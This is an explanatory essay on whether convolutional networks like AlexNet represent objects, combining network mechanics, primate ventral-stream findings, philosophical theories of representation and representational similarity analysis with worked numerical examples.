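# Do Convolutional Neural Networks Represent What They Recognise? Evidence from Network Structure, Brain Comparisons and Causal Tests

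## Convolutional networks, the visual cortex and the question

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that takes in an image as a grid of numbers, passes it through a series of layers, and outputs a label such as "dog" or "teapot". Engineers train it on a very large number of labelled photographs, without writing any rules for recognising dogs. An automatic procedure adjusts the network's internal settings until it labels most of the photographs correctly. Researchers have found that pictures of the same kind of thing tend to produce similar activity inside a trained network. A similar pattern appears in the regions of the visual cortex that monkeys and humans use to recognise objects.

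Neuroscientists routinely call this activity a representation of the objects, in both the network and the brain, but the word may not fit. Philosophers disagree about what a state must do to represent something, and on most accounts it must do more than be orderly or resemble a brain state. What does the resemblance between network and cortex show, and does that include representation?

### From pixels to a label

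The usual example is AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet challenge, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories of object. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton built the network and described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). It has eight layers, five convolutional followed by three "fully connected", with 650,000 units and 60 million adjustable numbers, most of them weights. A unit is a place in the network that holds one number for each image.

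The network receives an image as three grids of brightness values, for red, green and blue. The first layer slides small filters across it. A filter is a small grid of weights, and at each position the program multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. Suppose a three-by-three filter has 1s in its left column, 0s in the middle and −1s on the right. Over a patch whose columns have brightness 9, 5 and 1, each row contributes 9 − 1 = 8, so the total is 24. Over a patch of even brightness, the total is 0. The filter therefore detects vertical edges that are brighter on the left. The totals from all positions form a feature map, which shows where in the image such edges lie. AlexNet's first-layer filters are larger and cover all three colours, and each produces its own map.

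Next comes a threshold. The program sets every negative total to zero and leaves the positive ones alone, so that a unit with inputs x₁, x₂, … and weights w₁, w₂, … has the activation

max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b),

where b is an adjustable offset. This looks like a detail, but without some such step a stack of layers would collapse into one big weighted sum of pixels, and no weighted sum of pixels can tell dogs from teapots at every angle and in every light.

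After some of the convolutional layers, AlexNet also pools, keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood of a feature map. If an edge shifts by a pixel or two, the pooled value often stays the same. The next layer's filters run over these smaller maps instead of the pixels, so they respond to combinations of edges, and each unit depends on a larger part of the picture. Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, describes first-layer filters that look like striped patches, units in later layers that respond to parts of objects, and eventually units that respond to more complete things such as faces.

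In the fully connected layers, each unit takes a weighted sum over every unit in the layer below. The last layer has 1,000 units, one per category. The softmax function turns their scores z into probabilities, giving category k the probability exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀₀₀)), and the category with the highest probability is the label. The activation pattern of any layer is the list of values that its units take for one image. Most of the evidence about representation in networks concerns these patterns.

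The weights start out random, so the first labels are nonsense. For each training photograph, the program computes an error, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct label. The error is close to zero when that probability is close to one, and grows as the probability falls. A method called backpropagation then calculates how a small change in each weight would change the error, and the program adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Krizhevsky and his co-authors trained their network this way on 1.2 million labelled images. On test images from the 2010 contest, the network's first choice was wrong 37.5% of the time, and the right label was missing from its top five choices 17.0% of the time. *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, reports the result that made the network famous in 2012, when seven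 such networks working together had a top-five error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the best hand-engineered system.

The labels act directly only on the last layer, where units match categories because the engineers assigned one unit to each. Nobody specified how the middle layers should be organised, so any order there is a by-product of reducing the output error.

Convolutional networks no longer lead computer vision. *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (2026) reports that vision transformers, which relate all parts of an image to one another from the first layer on, are more accurate than convolutional networks of equal size on many standard tests, but take more resources to run on small devices. Newer convolutional designs have closed much of the accuracy gap, according to *What Does the Encoder Actually Decide?* (2026), and they remain a common choice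 for tasks such as finding small defects, as described in *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026).

### The ventral stream

Primates recognise objects with the help of the ventral stream, a chain of areas running from the back of the brain into the temporal lobe. Signals from the eye pass through a relay in the thalamus to V1, the primary visual cortex, and then through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex, or IT. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, put the delay from one area to the next at about 10 milliseconds, so activity across much of IT differs from image to image roughly 100 milliseconds after a picture appears. Monkeys can report what they saw within about 250 milliseconds and humans within about 350, including the time taken to move the hand.

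The ability at issue is core object recognition, which means identifying an object quickly from a brief view, with no hint about what will appear or where, despite changes in its position, size, angle, lighting and background. These changes make the task hard because almost every encounter with a car casts a new pattern on the retina, so a lookup table would not be enough. Two views of one car can differ more, point by point, than a car and a van seen from the same spot.

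DiCarlo and his co-authors use geometry to explain the problem. They treat the firing rates of a population of neurons as coordinates, so that each image is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. All the views of one car form a curved surface in that space. At the retina, the surfaces for different objects are crumpled together like sheets of paper in a ball, and no flat boundary separates them. By IT, they are flatter and further apart, and comparing a weighted sum of the firing rates with a threshold is enough to tell the objects apart. The ventral stream changes the format of the information without adding any, because everything IT carries about the car was already in the retinal image. AlexNet's last layer computes the same sort of weighted sum on the layer before it, which is one reason the comparison with IT is so tempting.

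Single IT neurons seldom respond to just one kind of object. A typical neuron in the same review responded strongly to about a tenth of 213 object pictures, and those pictures had no obvious feature in common. But weighted sums of the responses of a few hundred such neurons identify objects accurately, even when the objects move or change size by moderate amounts. Researchers therefore tend to study whole patterns of activity, in both the brain and the network.

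Some of the likeness between AlexNet and this pathway is deliberate. In the mid-twentieth century, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found two kinds of cell in the primary visual cortex of cats. Simple cells respond to a bar at a particular angle in a particular place, while complex cells respond to a bar at that angle anywhere within a small region. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built the Neocognitron, a computer model whose layers alternated between versions of the two. Filtering and pooling descend from this model. As Lindsay points out, a likeness can count as evidence that networks and brains compute in similar ways only if engineers did not build it in.

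### What electrodes and fMRI record

Neurons send signals as brief electrical pulses called spikes, which a nearby electrode can record with millisecond precision. To compare these spikes with a network, researchers turn them into a table of numbers. In the recordings used in *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity*, two macaques viewed pictures of 64 objects on natural backgrounds for a tenth of a second each. The experimenters counted spikes at 168 sites in IT from 70 to 170 milliseconds after each picture appeared, then averaged the counts over at least 25 showings. This gave each picture a list of 168 numbers, comparable to an activation pattern in a network. Newer datasets are much larger. *A modular semantic-structural pipeline for visual decoding from primate spiking data* (2026), for example, uses recordings from 15 electrode arrays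 in V1, V4 and IT of two macaques, and more than 20,000 photographs.

Electrodes sample only a small fraction of the neurons in a region. For *Resting fMRI functional connectivity reflects fluctuations in inhibitory interneuron activity* (2026), researchers placed bundles of fine wires in IT, each in about one cubic millimetre of tissue. They isolated 157 neurons across five monkeys, while a single cubic millimetre of cortex holds tens of thousands. Electrode placement can also affect the result. *Shape Similarity, Better than Semantic Membership, Accounts for the Structure* reports no cluster of responses made up only of faces, probably because the electrodes were not aimed at the patches of IT where face-responsive neurons gather.

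Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), by contrast, covers the whole brain and needs no surgery, which is why most of the human evidence comes from it. But it measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in the oxygen level of the blood near active neurons. It takes these measurements in voxels, small boxes of tissue that often contain millions of neurons. It is also slow. *Recent advances in understanding object recognition in the human brain* (Wardle and Baker, 2020) gives a typical resolution of two seconds, while recognising an object takes a fraction of a second. The link between blood oxygen and neural activity is also not perfectly understood. *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (Epp, Castrillón and colleagues, 2025) reported places where the fMRI signal and the tissue's use of oxygen moved in opposite directions, though how common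 this is remains in dispute because estimates of oxygen use are noisy.

Brain recordings are partial and noisy, whereas every unit's activation in a network can be read exactly and is identical each time the same image goes in. When AlexNet and a brain fail to match, the mismatch may therefore come from the brain measurements. Comparisons are further complicated by species, because most electrode data come from monkeys and most fMRI data from humans. DiCarlo and colleagues describe the human counterpart of monkey IT as likely but not well established.

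### Structure, resemblance and representation

Researchers who study networks and brains easily confuse three claims that need different evidence: that a network has orderly internal structure, that this structure resembles the brain's, and that the network represents things in the world.

Structure is the easiest to establish. It depends only on the numbers inside one system, so anyone with the network can check it by measuring how far apart the activation patterns for different images lie. But a system can have structure without understanding what it groups. Photographs of ships tend to contain a lot of blue, so even raw pixels will group ships together to some extent.

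A network can resemble a brain for uninteresting reasons. If a network and a monkey are shown the same photographs, their responses may vary together because of something simple in the photographs. Wardle and Baker similarly note that a network may correlate equally well with brain activity and human judgements while sharing different things with each. Equal accuracy is no better evidence that a network and a person recognise objects in the same way. Wardle and Baker describe a widely used network that labelled a picture of a cat with the texture of elephant skin as an Indian elephant, whereas people call it a cat.

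Representation is a relation between a state and something outside it. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle, the physical or computational state that does the representing, from the content, which is what that state is about. When AlexNet processes a photograph of a spaniel, the list of numbers in its second-to-last layer is a candidate vehicle, and the presence of a dog would be its content, if it has any. Measuring the vehicle, however precisely, does not by itself settle its content. The same content can also have different vehicles, such as a pattern of spikes in IT or the written word "dog".

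Much of the neuroscience uses "representation" for the vehicle alone. DiCarlo and colleagues, for instance, define the IT representation as the pattern of spikes, over space and time, in the neurons that project out of IT. This definition works for physiology, but it means that IT has a representation whenever those neurons fire, even if the firing is not about anything. We therefore cannot infer from an "IT representation" in this sense that the activity represents dogs.

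Whether a network models the brain is also a separate question from whether it represents what it recognises. Lindsay separates functional models, which only reproduce a system's outputs, from mechanistic ones, whose parts also correspond to the system's parts. If a convolutional network is taken as a mechanistic model, each round of filtering, thresholding and pooling stands for an area such as V1 or V4. But it stands for that area to the scientist, much as a wooden wing in a wind tunnel stands for a real wing to an engineer, although nothing inside the wooden wing is about air. Conversely, a network that reads handwritten postcodes might represent digits even if it is a very poor model of any brain.

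The two questions connect at one point. If activity in IT represents objects, and a network copies the features of IT that make this so, then the network's activity presumably represents objects too. This argument depends on the second premise, and a network could match IT closely on some measure without copying any of those features.

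## What a state must do to count as a representation

A network that copied the right features of IT would represent objects if IT does, so we need to know which features those are. The obvious candidate is activity that appears when, and only when, a dog is in view, but few philosophers think this is enough. Most of their theories of representation began as proposals about what to add.

### Covariation and its limits

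Tree rings covary with the age of the tree, so anyone who counts them can learn how old it is. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives this as a case of natural information, which one thing carries about another whenever a lawful connection ties the two together. Such connections are everywhere, and they need no mind or brain at either end. Information theory measures how tight a connection is by its mutual information:

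I(s; r) = H(s) − H(s | r)

Here s is a feature of the world, such as whether a photograph shows a dog, and r is a response. H(s) is the entropy of s, or the uncertainty about s in bits, and H(s | r) is the uncertainty that remains once we know r. If half the photographs show dogs, H(s) is one bit. Knowing a unit's response removes the whole bit if the unit is active for every dog photograph and no others, and removes none if it is active at random.

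Responding to something is not enough to represent it. A sunburn, for example, is a response to the sun but doesn't represent it. Certain cells in the pancreas carry a good deal of information about blood sugar. When blood sugar rises, more sugar enters the cell, the cell burns it, and the products cause the cell to release insulin. Yet it seems odd to say that the cell represents the sugar, because the chemistry explains everything the cell does, and adding that its state is about sugar explains nothing more.

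Covariation also leaves no room for mistakes. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) points out that information in this sense is always true, whereas a representation can be false. If a shadow at dusk activates a unit that normally responds to dogs, the unit has not made a mistake, because it covaries with, and so carries information about, both dogs and certain shadows. The same paper compares a thermometer with a warm rock, which also carries information about the temperature. A natural way to distinguish them is that only the thermometer has the function of showing the temperature. That function comes from the people who make and read thermometers, so the explanation does not extend to an organ such as the pancreas, which nobody made to be read.

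Fred Dretske, in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), tried to derive functions from learning. On his account, a state comes to carry information about dogs during a learning period, and it is in error if something else triggers it afterwards. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* calls this the most sustained attempt to build representation out of information, but finds a difficulty with the learning period. It is hard to say when an animal stops learning, whereas AlexNet's learning period ends when the engineers stop adjusting the weights. But if every dog in the training photographs stood on grass, the training would not settle whether the state was about dogs or about dogs on grass.

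### Ramsey's challenge

In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) argues that anyone who calls a state a representation must explain how it functions as one inside the system. He calls this the job description challenge. As a graduate student in San Diego in the 1980s, he asked researchers how the internal units of their neural networks served as representations, and they often shrugged and replied "what else could they be doing". Ramsey thinks this reply reverses the burden of proof. A theory of content does not meet the challenge, because it explains what a state is about only once we assume that the state is a representation. Ward (2026) restates the challenge by separating the question of how a state functions as a representation from the question of what it is about.

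Ramsey's main target is the receptor notion, on which a state represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it. Akagi's *Representation Re-construed* gives examples of what qualifies: edge-detecting cells in V1, fly-detecting cells in a frog's brain, and the mechanism by which a Venus flytrap detects its prey. Gładziejewski (2015), in *Predictive coding and representationalism*, explains the objection by contrasting the frog's cells with a fuel gauge. Both respond reliably to something, but a driver looks at the gauge to find out how much fuel is left, and nobody uses the frog's cells that way. A fly excites them and they make the tongue snap, so they are just a link in a causal chain. Ramsey calls such links "relay circuits".

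He does accept the representations in older theories that treat the mind as a symbol-processing program. If the brain solves a problem by running a model of it, the parts of the model must stand for parts of the problem, or the explanation fails. Similarly, an internal step counts as addition only if its input and output states stand for numbers. He mostly rejects the representations in theories built on neural networks. A unit that responds to dogs and thereby raises the score for "dog" closely resembles the frog's cells, so on his view even a well-connected dog unit may represent nothing.

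This is a serious drawback, since edge cells in V1 are a textbook case of neural representation, but Ramsey accepts it. He thinks that whether the brain uses representations is an open empirical question, and that many of the theories he criticises could turn out to be right without them. It is also doubtful that familiar objects such as gauges and maps should set the standard for brains. Gładziejewski, who borrows the method of comparing a brain state with a familiar representation, concedes that there may be ways to meet the challenge other than showing a close resemblance.

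### Maps in the head

Gładziejewski's example of a familiar representation is a map, which meets his four conditions. First, it is structurally similar to its target, because the lines on a street map have the same arrangement as the streets. Second, it guides action, as when a visitor uses it to choose her turnings on the way to the station. Third, it can be detached from its target, since she could have planned the walk the night before with none of the streets in view. Fourth, its user can detect its errors. If the map shows a bridge that has since fallen down, she will find out when she gets to the river. He argues that the brain's internal models meet all four conditions if predictive coding is right. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input.

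Detachment is a demanding condition, and AlexNet does not easily meet it. The network produces activation patterns only when given an image, so it cannot use its pattern for a dog when there is no picture to process. Ward similarly holds that states that direct behaviour count as representations only if they can be separated from particular behaviours.

Structural similarity has a precise definition, which Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, takes from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Take a set of vehicles with a relation V among them, and a set of things in the world with a relation H among them. The two sets correspond if some function f pairs the vehicles with the things so that, for every two vehicles v₁ and v₂,

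V(v₁, v₂) if and only if H(f(v₁), f(v₂)).

On a map, the vehicles are dots and f takes each dot to its city. V might be "is within two centimetres of" and H "is within 100 kilometres of".

This condition is far too easy to satisfy. We can pair three pebbles, in any order, with Paris, Berlin and Madrid, and define V as the relation that holds between two pebbles whenever their cities are less than 1,000 kilometres apart. V then holds only between the Paris pebble and the Berlin pebble, so the correspondence is perfect and the pebbles would count as a map of the three cities. The same method works for any set with enough members, including the units of an untrained network.

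Correspondences can be almost as easy to find using ordinary physical relations as they are using V, which nobody would have thought of without looking at the cities first. Artiga describes a cell in a cricket's hearing organ that is "on" when there is ultrasound from a bat and "off" when there is not. Say the cell fires 50 times as fast when it is on, and ultrasound has 20,000 times the frequency of background noise. The relation between the firing rates then corresponds to the relation between the frequencies, so a simple detector qualifies as a map. Critics such as Marco Facchin have used cases like this to argue that structural representations do not differ from detectors. Morgan adds that structural representations occur in plants, so even a genuine one need not be part of a mind.

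### Shea's reply

For Shea, a correspondence counts only if the system exploits it in performing its function. Artiga quotes Shea as saying that relations among the vehicles should "make a difference to downstream computations or behavior". The pebbles fail this test because nothing depends on how they are related. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, explains that Shea ties functions to robust behaviours that selection or learning has stabilised. Naming objects would be such a function for AlexNet.

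Artiga adopts a test for exploitation from Shea and others. An experimenter improves or spoils the match between the two relations, while keeping each vehicle tied to its own target, and sees whether the system does better or worse. Suppose the cricket were injected with a substance that made its cell fire 100 times as fast when on as when off, instead of 50 times. The cell would still come on for ultrasound and go off without it, so the cricket would escape from bats as well as before. This shows that the cricket uses the two states but not the relation between them.

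The test may give a surprising result for V1. Neighbouring cells there respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field, so their layout forms a sort of map. One explanation is that this saves wiring, because cells that deal with adjacent places need strong connections with each other. If that is the only reason, moving the cells around without changing their connections would not affect the animal's sight. The brain would then not be using the layout as a map, even though an anatomist could read it as one.

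Synchronised firing is a better candidate. On one hypothesis, when a cell that responds to yellow and a cell that responds to roundness fire in synchrony, cells further along detect this and the brain treats yellowness and roundness as belonging to one object. If so, a relation between vehicles (firing in synchrony) stands for a relation in the world (belonging to the same object), and later cells respond to it.

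Artiga still doubts that structure is what makes something a representation. On a loose reading of "exploit", the cricket's cell qualifies again. Stricter readings exclude it, but then the additional conditions, rather than structure, may provide the whole explanation, and the mechanisms that meet them may have little else in common. He also says that those who argue that neural networks are structural representations have described correspondences, but still need to show that disrupting the relations, and only the relations, makes a network worse at its task.

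It isn't clear whether AlexNet would pass this test. Its last layer processes one activation pattern at a time and never compares the pattern for a dog with the pattern for a wolf. But the layer computes weighted sums, which change little when their inputs change little, so patterns that lie close together get similar scores. Whether that counts as exploiting the distances depends on how strictly one reads Shea.

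### Is there one thing to define?

Some philosophers think that searching for a definition is a mistake. Frances Egan, whose view is usually called deflationism, holds that a computational theory of vision specifies the mathematical function that a mechanism computes. She treats the claim that the mechanism's states are about edges or dogs as a gloss, which researchers add to connect the mathematics with the ability they want to explain. On this view, the theory of AlexNet consists of its weighted sums and thresholds, and "dog" is a label we use to keep track of what they are useful for.

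In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond asks what talk of representation does for neuroscience, setting aside what representation is. He argues that it lets researchers use the structure of something they understand to describe something they don't. One of his examples is the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating astronomical relationships. Researchers describe one part of it, a pin in a slot, as representing an irregularity in the Moon's motion. This description gives them a model of how the part moves and shows which features of the device have to match the model. The description is useful whether or not the part represents the Moon in any strict sense.

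Usefulness to researchers is also too easy a standard to meet. Climate scientists can treat tree rings as a record of old droughts, though the tree does not use them that way. If AlexNet represents dogs only in this sense, the claim is true but we learn little about AlexNet from it. Richmond's version is stricter because the borrowed structure has to fit the system's causal workings, and testing whether it fits requires much the same experiments as Shea's account.

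Scientists may not have a settled concept of representation for philosophers to define. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, ran a survey that 736 researchers completed, and analysed the answers of the psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers. Participants read short accounts of experiments in which part of the brain responded to pictures such as faces. They then rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that the activity "represented" the pictures, "carried information" about them, "responded" to them and so on. The great majority said that cognition involves representations, but the neuroscientists and psychologists on average neither agreed nor disagreed that the activity in these experiments represented what the person saw. They agreed more with descriptions that used "responding" and "processing".

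Favela and Machery varied the stories to see what would change these answers. It made almost no difference whether the response came from a single neuron or a whole brain area. Psychologists were more willing to say "represents" if the area responded only to faces than if it also responded to houses, but the effect among neuroscientists was too small to be significant. Adding that the area belonged to a wider network for recognising faces had no detectable effect on whether people said "represents". This is awkward for the many philosophers who treat use as essential to representation. In the last story, an area that responded to faces also responded once to a house, and the scientists were unwilling to call this a misrepresentation.

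Favela and Machery conclude that the concept may be imprecise, and consider whether scientists should reform it or drop it. The ratings clustered around their average, so the survey doesn't suggest that participants fell into groups that each had a different, definite meaning in mind. Perhaps some participants thought that a paragraph and a graph gave them too little information to judge. Still, the results make it risky to infer that a network represents dogs from the premise that neuroscientists would say the same of similar activity in IT.

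### From definitions to measurements

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, are more optimistic. They think neuroscientists already agree, in practice, on what sort of evidence matters. Their running example is an experiment to find out whether some neural response r represents the ripeness of an apple, s, as opposed to other features, n, such as its colour. Three of their four measures have formulas:

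sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

invariance = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s)

Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about a feature, such as an apple's ripeness, that the response removes. Specificity is the share of the response's variability that the feature accounts for. Invariance is high if other features make no difference to the response among apples of equal ripeness.

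The same pair of units can score differently on sensitivity, specificity and invariance. Suppose half of a set of photographs show dogs and half are bright, independently of each other. One unit in a network is on only for dogs, and another is on only for bright pictures. The pair has four equally likely states, so H(r) is two bits, one of which concerns dogs. Its sensitivity to dogs is 1/1 = 1, but its specificity is only 1/2. Its invariance to brightness is 1 − 1/1 = 0, because brightness accounts for all the remaining variation in the pair's state among the dog photographs. If the second unit went on and off at random instead, specificity would stay at 1/2 and invariance would rise to 1.

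All these values depend on which other features the experimenter included. If every ripe apple in the study is red, a response to redness will look like a response to ripeness. Experimenters can test for this by comparing apples of the same colour and checking whether the response still carries information about ripeness, which Pohl and colleagues measure as I(s; r | n) / H(s | n). Even careful controls may not settle what a response represents. Parts of the parietal cortex respond to the number of items in a display, but an fMRI study found that the number producing the strongest response changed with the size of the items. Some researchers therefore suspect that these areas track a mixture of number and size.

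Since the ventral stream adds no information to the retinal image, sensitivity can only fall or stay level from one stage to the next. If IT or AlexNet's later layers carry information about dogs, the earlier stages carry at least as much. Specificity and invariance, however, tend to increase at later stages.

The fourth measure is functionality, which a response has if later processes get their information about the feature from it. Correlations alone cannot establish this causal role. For example, activity might spill over from an area that represents ripeness into a neighbouring area that plays no part in the decision to eat, and that area's activity would then predict both the ripeness and the decision. The best way to rule this out is to alter the response directly while keeping the apple the same. Comparing how brains and networks arrange their responses involves no such intervention,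 and Pohl and colleagues say that these comparisons are mainly about something other than whether a system represents a feature.

Harding suggests that a set of activation patterns represents a property if the patterns carry information about it, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the patterns can misrepresent it. She offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory and does not claim they are necessary and sufficient. She designed them for networks that process language, but they apply just as well to other layered networks.

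To test for information, a researcher trains a probe, a separate classifier that tries to predict the property from the patterns. If the probe does well on new inputs, the patterns carry information about the property. But the network may have nothing that reads the patterns as the probe does. To test for use, the researcher alters a pattern until probes become less certain about the property, leaves the other information in place, and checks whether the network's output gets worse. Leaving the other information in place is hard because one pattern can carry information about many properties, so a change that removes "dog" may also remove "furry". Ablation is a less precise version of this test that silences whole units.

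A researcher tests for misrepresentation by correcting the pattern and checking whether the model's output improves. Harding imagines a language model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it has classed "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the pattern so that probes classify the word as a noun. If the model becomes more likely to accept the sentence, the original pattern misrepresented the word. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same three criteria to a small network whose task might involve judging whether faces have the same expression. When the internal state for "same" occurs with two different expressions, this error helps explain why the network gives the wrong label.

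*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's criteria tie representation to a particular task, which makes claims about what a network represents less general and less explanatory. This matters little for AlexNet, which has only one task. The same paper drops the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain success and failure by themselves. Even if that is right, there is reason to keep the criterion, because a state that could never be wrong about dogs would only carry information about them, as tree rings carry information about a tree's age.

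### A checklist

Most of these accounts turn on one or more of four questions about an activation pattern, or about activity in IT:

1. **Information.** Does the state vary with the feature, even when other features stay the same?
2. **Structure.** Do relations among the states mirror relations among the things, and did someone specify those relations before looking for a match?
3. **Use.** Does later processing depend on the state because of the information it carries?
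4. **Error.** Can the state be wrong about the feature, in a way that would explain a mistake by the system?

Many accounts require a representation to carry information about what it represents, but very few treat that as enough. Structure matters most to philosophers who take maps as their starting example of representation. Answering yes to the third question would not satisfy Ramsey, who would ask what makes the state more than a relay that passes a signal along.

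Suppose a unit in AlexNet's second-to-last layer is active for dogs and almost nothing else, and we set all its outgoing weights to zero. The unit still carries nearly all the information there is about whether the picture shows a dog. It may even mirror some structure, if it responds more strongly to typical dogs than to odd ones. But silencing it or forcing it on will not change any label. If it fires for a fox, no wrong label results, and correcting it improves nothing. The error could mislead a researcher who was watching the unit, but it would not affect the network.

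The unit therefore represents dogs if covariation is enough, but on almost no other account. A probe could still detect dogs from its activity with near-perfect accuracy, and a comparison with IT based only on activity would treat it like any other unit. If we then restore one weight so that the unit raises the score for "beagle", its activity stays the same for every image but now affects the network's output.

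## Comparing the geometry of network and brain activity

AlexNet's second-to-last layer has 4,096 units, while a recording from IT covers a few hundred neurons or voxels, and nobody knows which unit corresponds to which neuron. There may be no correct matching, since even two monkeys have different numbers of neurons, so their brains can't be matched one-to-one. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) doesn't require a matching. Researchers compare the network's responses to different images with each other, do the same for the brain's responses, and then check whether the two sets of comparisons agree.

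### RSA with four images

*Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) divides the method into three steps. First, researchers choose a brain region or a network layer and record its response to each image. Second, they measure how far apart the responses are for every pair of images and put the distances in a table called the dissimilarity matrix. Third, they correlate the network's matrix with the brain's. Neuroscientists call the pattern of distances a representational geometry, but the calculation works on any lists of numbers, whether or not they represent anything.

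Take a layer with only two units. Its activation patterns are (4, 1) for a picture of a cat, (3, 1) for a dog, (1, 4) for a car and (1, 3) for a chair. The Euclidean distance between two patterns x and y is

d(x, y) = √((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)²).

For the cat and the car, this is √(3² + 3²) = √18, or about 4.24. Suppose we have also recorded responses to the same four pictures in cortex and worked out a dissimilarity for each pair:

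| Pair | Network distance | Rank | Cortical dissimilarity | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | √1 = 1.00 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| car–chair | √1 = 1.00 | 1.5 | 3 | 2 |
| dog–chair | √8 ≈ 2.83 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| dog–car | √13 ≈ 3.61 | 4.5 | 7 | 4 |
| cat–chair | √13 ≈ 3.61 | 4.5 | 8 | 5 |
| cat–car | √18 ≈ 4.24 | 6 | 9 | 6 |

The two sets of numbers are on different scales, so it makes more sense to compare their order than their sizes. We rank the pairs from closest to furthest, and tied pairs share the average of their ranks. Spearman's rank correlation is then the ordinary correlation between the two columns of ranks. The average rank is 3.5. If we subtract it from every rank, multiply the two results for each pair and add up the products, we get 16.5. The squares add up to 16.5 for the network and 17.5 for the cortex, so the correlation is

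ρ = 16.5 / √(16.5 × 17.5) ≈ 0.97.

The two orders never conflict, and only the ties in the network's distances keep the score below 1.

Many studies use correlation distance instead of Euclidean distance. It is one minus the correlation between two patterns, and it ignores differences in their overall level of activity. It would be useless here, because two patterns of only two numbers always correlate at either 1 or −1. Some studies also replace Spearman's correlation with Kendall's τ_A. To calculate it, we take every two rows of the table and check whether the same pair of images is further apart in both the network and the cortex. The 15 comparisons give 13 agreements, no disagreements and two ties, so τ_A is 13/15, or about 0.87. The same data therefore score 0.97 on Spearman's correlation and 0.87 on τ_A, which is a reason to check how researchers calculated their scores before comparing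 studies.

The standard way to check whether 0.97 is more than luck is to shuffle the image labels in one matrix and recalculate the score. Four labels have 24 possible orders, and two of them give a score this high (the real order, and the one that swaps cat with car and dog with chair). That is 8% of the orders, so four images cannot reach the usual 5% significance threshold, however good the match. Real experiments use far more images, and the number of pairs grows quickly. For example, 92 images make 4,186 pairs.

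### The noise ceiling

A score of 0.3 might be poor or excellent, depending on the noise in the brain data. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021) explain in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* how to estimate the best score any model could get. People's dissimilarity matrices differ, partly because their brains differ and partly because fMRI is noisy. A model produces only one matrix, so at best it can match what people's matrices have in common.

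Researchers don't know the exact noise ceiling, so they estimate a lower and an upper bound. For the lower bound, they correlate each participant's matrix with the average of the other participants' matrices. The result is a bit too low, because an average over a few people is itself noisy. For the upper bound, they include the participant's own matrix in the average. This makes the result too high, because the matrix is partly being correlated with itself. The true ceiling should lie between the two.

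By convention, a model that reaches the lower bound of the noise ceiling is considered to explain everything in the data that can be explained. But noise lowers that bound, so a mediocre model can reach it if the scans are noisy enough.

### What a match can establish

In the four-image example, the layer and the cortex both put the cat near the dog and far from the car. If this result came from a real experiment with enough images, we could conclude that the two emphasise the same distinctions among those images. We would still have to work out how much of the checklist this settles.

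It would give some support to **information**, if the animals reliably produce different patterns from the car and the chair. But the difference might come from fur or rounded outlines, in the cortex as well as in the network. (Confounds like this are a large subject, which a later section takes up.)

The **structure** item on the checklist is whether relations among the states mirror relations among the things themselves. A match between distances in a network and distances in a brain doesn't test this, because it relates one set of possible vehicles to another. To test it, researchers need a third matrix, made from a description of the objects and fixed in advance, with (for instance) a 0 for two animals and a 1 for an animal and an artefact. Kriegeskorte and Kievit's version of RSA allows for this comparison.

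RSA tests for neither **use** nor **error**. Disconnecting both units from the later layers would leave every number in the table the same. If the network mislabels the chair as a car, the dissimilarity matrix shows only that the two patterns are close together, which they would be even if it had labelled the chair correctly. Nothing in such a matrix marks a response as mistaken.

A match could still matter to the argument that a network represents objects because it reproduces the right features of IT. But RSA can show only that the network reproduces the distances between IT's responses, and these distances are the right features only if later brain areas use them.

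### From monkeys to AlexNet

*Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues, 2008), one of the first large applications of RSA, compared monkey and human responses to the same 92 pictures of isolated objects. Electrodes had recorded 674 IT neurons in two monkeys, one cell at a time, and fMRI measured 316 voxels in the corresponding region in four people. The monkey and human dissimilarity matrices correlated at 0.49.

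Both species had the same clusters. Animate things were separate from inanimate ones, and faces and bodies formed groups within the animate cluster. The face group included animal faces that look quite unlike human ones. The clustering procedure had no access to category labels, so the researchers had not built these groups in. The two species also agreed within the main categories, with a correlation of 0.51 among animate pictures and 0.20 among inanimate ones. They did not agree among the 12 human faces (−0.05), but this is a small sample.

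The clusters were far weaker in early visual cortex. In human IT, pairs of one animate and one inanimate thing were on average 36 percentile points more dissimilar than pairs that were both animate or both inanimate. In early visual cortex the gap was between 2 and 7 points, depending on how many voxels the researchers included. Yet the matrices for human IT and human early visual cortex still correlated at 0.38, probably because things with similar shapes produced similar activity in both. Two regions can therefore correlate this strongly even when one is organised by category and the other hardly at all, which matters for interpreting every score below.

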